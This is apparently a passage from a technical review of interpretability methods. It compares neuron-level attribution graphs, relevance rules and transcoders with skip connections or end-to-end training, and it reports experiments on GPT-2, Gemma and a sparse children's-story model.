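| GELU or SiLU neuron | The factor that multiplies the neuron's input |
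| Product of two numbers in a gated MLP | Half of the product |

The rules for normalisation and attention are the same as in an ordinary attribution graph. The other two replace the transcoder.

GELU, GPT-2's activation function, multiplies its input $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The rule keeps $\Phi(x)$ at its original value. The table compares the resulting estimates with those from the gradient.

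| Change in $x$ | True change in output | Gradient | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | −1.11 | −1.09 | −0.98 |
| 2 to 0 | −1.95 | −2.17 | −1.95 |
| −0.75 to 0 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 2 to −2 | −2.00 | −4.34 | −3.91 |

The rule is exact when we set the input to zero, because its line runs from the current point to the origin. The gradient is more accurate for the smaller change from 2 to 1. But GELU is almost flat at −0.75, so the gradient predicts that setting the input to zero will have almost no effect. Both estimates are poor when the input changes sign, which may happen under the strong suppression common in case studies.

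Gemma, Llama and Qwen use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers computed from the residual stream. If the numbers are 3 and 2, the neuron's output is 6. Multiplying each number by its gradient gives an attribution of 6 for each and a total of 12, twice the real output. The half rule halves each attribution to 3, so the total is 6. But if an intervention sets only one of the numbers to zero, the output falls by 6, while the rule predicts a fall of 3.

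Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the rules against real interventions on 100 pairs of sentences like the John and Mary example, in which the model has to choose between two names. The second sentence in each pair swaps the names' roles. They replaced one component's activation in the first sentence with its value in the second, and measured how the difference between the names' logits changed. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the measured effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.006 with estimates from ordinary gradients and 0.956 with estimates from the relevance rules.

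The rules also did better than gradients on the seven other models, which came from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. The improvement was largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The calculation needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching.

The estimates held attention and normalisation constant, but in the experiments both could respond to the change. A linear estimate with frozen attention can therefore predict real effects well, at least for this task. The result doesn't validate a neuron graph, because researchers replaced whole components rather than single neurons, a correlation doesn't show whether the predicted effects are the right size, and all the sentences follow three similar templates.

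Arora and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to individual neurons and, according to Shabalin and Piotrowski, found circuits that in some settings were as sparse and faithful as those made from learned features.

Shabalin and Piotrowski used a neuron graph to look for the source of distressed language in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model impossible number puzzles and had the user reject its answers, which made its replies increasingly frustrated. They computed a steering vector from these replies that produces the same tone on a short prompt, then traced which neurons the vector affected. They used a language model to pick out 41 neurons that seemed related to emotion. Multiplying those neurons' output weights by −4 lowered the average distress rating from 5.1 to 3.9 out of 10, and the share of conversations rated 5 or higher from 66% to 31%.

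Scores on two standard benchmarks, MMLU and TruthfulQA, barely changed, so the edit didn't simply damage the model. This is reasonable evidence that the graph led to relevant neurons, but it doesn't test the edge weights, and the language model's selection may explain part of the success. Applying the same edit to 41 other neurons from the same layers would help separate these explanations.

Neuron graphs are somewhat harder to read. Olah distinguishes between whether an explanation captures the true mechanism and whether it does so in the simplest way. Neurons do well on the first criterion but often poorly on the second. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 respond to it. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "Ted". One of Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders has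 features that respond only to "red", and two of these are approximately weighted sums of a few neurons.

A test on 1,500 common word pairs, such as "public health", shows the difference more systematically. For each pair, the researchers picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text on which each of the two was most active. That text contained the pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and for almost none of the neurons.

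### Skip connections and end-to-end training

A skip connection adds a linear map from the transcoder's input straight to its output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b$$

With a linear skip connection, a transcoder's features only have to explain what a linear map can't. In their joint report on attribution graphs, Lindsey and colleagues found that adding skip connections to per-layer transcoders lowered reconstruction error at the same sparsity. On GPT-2, it did not generally improve replacement scores, except when very few features were active. On Llama 3.2 1B, it gave some net advantage. They suspect that the skip connection also passes on errors from earlier layers, which lowers the replacement score but doesn't raise the reconstruction error.

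Shabalin and Piotrowski saw something similar with the reduced set of neurons described earlier, where a trained linear map adjusts the neurons' output. Adding a skip connection improved reconstruction but brought the replacement model's output no closer to the real model's.

A skip connection contributes the same matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ to the Jacobian on every prompt. It could therefore help capture the part of the MLP's response that never varies, but we can't tell from replacement scores whether it does.

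Another weakness is that researchers usually train each transcoder on the real model's activations, so its training inputs don't include errors from other transcoders. End-to-end training addresses this. Lindsey and colleagues took GPT-2 transcoders that had finished ordinary training, put them all into the model at once without error terms, and trained them further to match both the real model's output and each MLP's output.

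| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the real model's output | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Fraction of variance unexplained | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

The output became considerably more accurate, reconstruction stayed about the same and the graphs became slightly less complete. A later transcoder can learn to compensate for an earlier one's errors, so the final output can match even when individual layers respond incorrectly. This compensation would improve the output on ordinary text but could make predictions about interventions worse. Lindsey and colleagues did not pursue the method further, but suggest that more weight on reconstruction or a different end-to-end loss might work better.

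Further training on the prompts of interest, or on text close to them, also seems worth trying, because *Circuit-Diff* showed that more training on general text did little for prompts about an edited fact. Unlike training on general text, repeating a narrow set of prompts could produce a datapoint feature, as it did in Olah's network. Researchers should therefore check the effects of interventions as well as whether the error nodes shrink.

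### Testing methods on known neurons

Methods are easier to compare when we know what they should find. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained new MLPs to copy an MLP of the same type from Gemma 3 4B. A copy with the same number of neurons as the original, 10,240, explained 97.7% of the variance but closely matched only 72.6% of the original neurons. A copy with half as many neurons matched 28.2% of the original neurons. One with an eighth as many matched 0.9%, although it still explained about 85% of the variance.

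Training a copy on outputs alone missed more than a quarter of the neurons, even though the copy had the right size and form. A transcoder has a different form and must also keep most of its features inactive, so we shouldn't expect a low reconstruction error to guarantee the right features.

*Sparse Transformer* provides a language model for such tests. The model has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active affect the output at each token. In the earlier comparison, where a transcoder recovered these neurons better than a sparse autoencoder did, both methods were also limited to eight active features. The transcoder kept its advantage when the paper changed this limit. With four active features, its output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.661 with the real ones, compared with 0.378 for the autoencoder.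 The advantage therefore doesn't depend on the transcoder having exactly the same form as the MLP.

Using a model like this can also make explanations more faithful. Its neurons are already sparse and mostly easy to interpret, so its graphs need no transcoder. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Keeping only 11 neurons and setting all the others to zero preserved 95% of this probability, while removing those 11 left 20% of it. Setting a neuron for hunger to −5 times its value made "eat" much less likely and words such as "spin" and "wonder" more likely. For 14 of 15 other prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached the 95% level.

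These experiments test which neurons matter, but not how accurately a linear graph would predict the effects of changing them. Removing the transcoder leaves other approximations in place, because attention and normalisation still respond to interventions. The limit of eight also means that if an intervention turns one neuron off, the ninth most active neuron takes its place, and a graph of the original eight can't predict that neuron's output.

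Sparsity also has a price. The sparse model needed eight times as many MLP neurons as an ordinary model with about the same loss. Across 35 models of different widths and sparsities, the loss roughly followed

$$\mathcal{L} = 1.696\; M^{-0.038}\, K^{-0.015}$$

where $K$ is the number of active neurons per token and $M$ is the number of neurons per layer divided by the width of the residual stream. By this formula, lowering $K$ from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the same loss. The paper considers this a promising trade for larger models, but a five-layer model of children's stories is a long way from Gemma or Claude. A graph of a sparse model also explains only that model, so it can't replace a graph of an ordinary model that people already use.

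The paper also trained an ordinary dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to copy one of the sparse layers, with a normalised error of 0.078. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's activity, which resembles the superposition suspected in large models. Researchers could train transcoders on the dense copy and check whether the features recover the sparse neurons. They could then suppress those features in the copy and compare the results with the transcoders' predictions.
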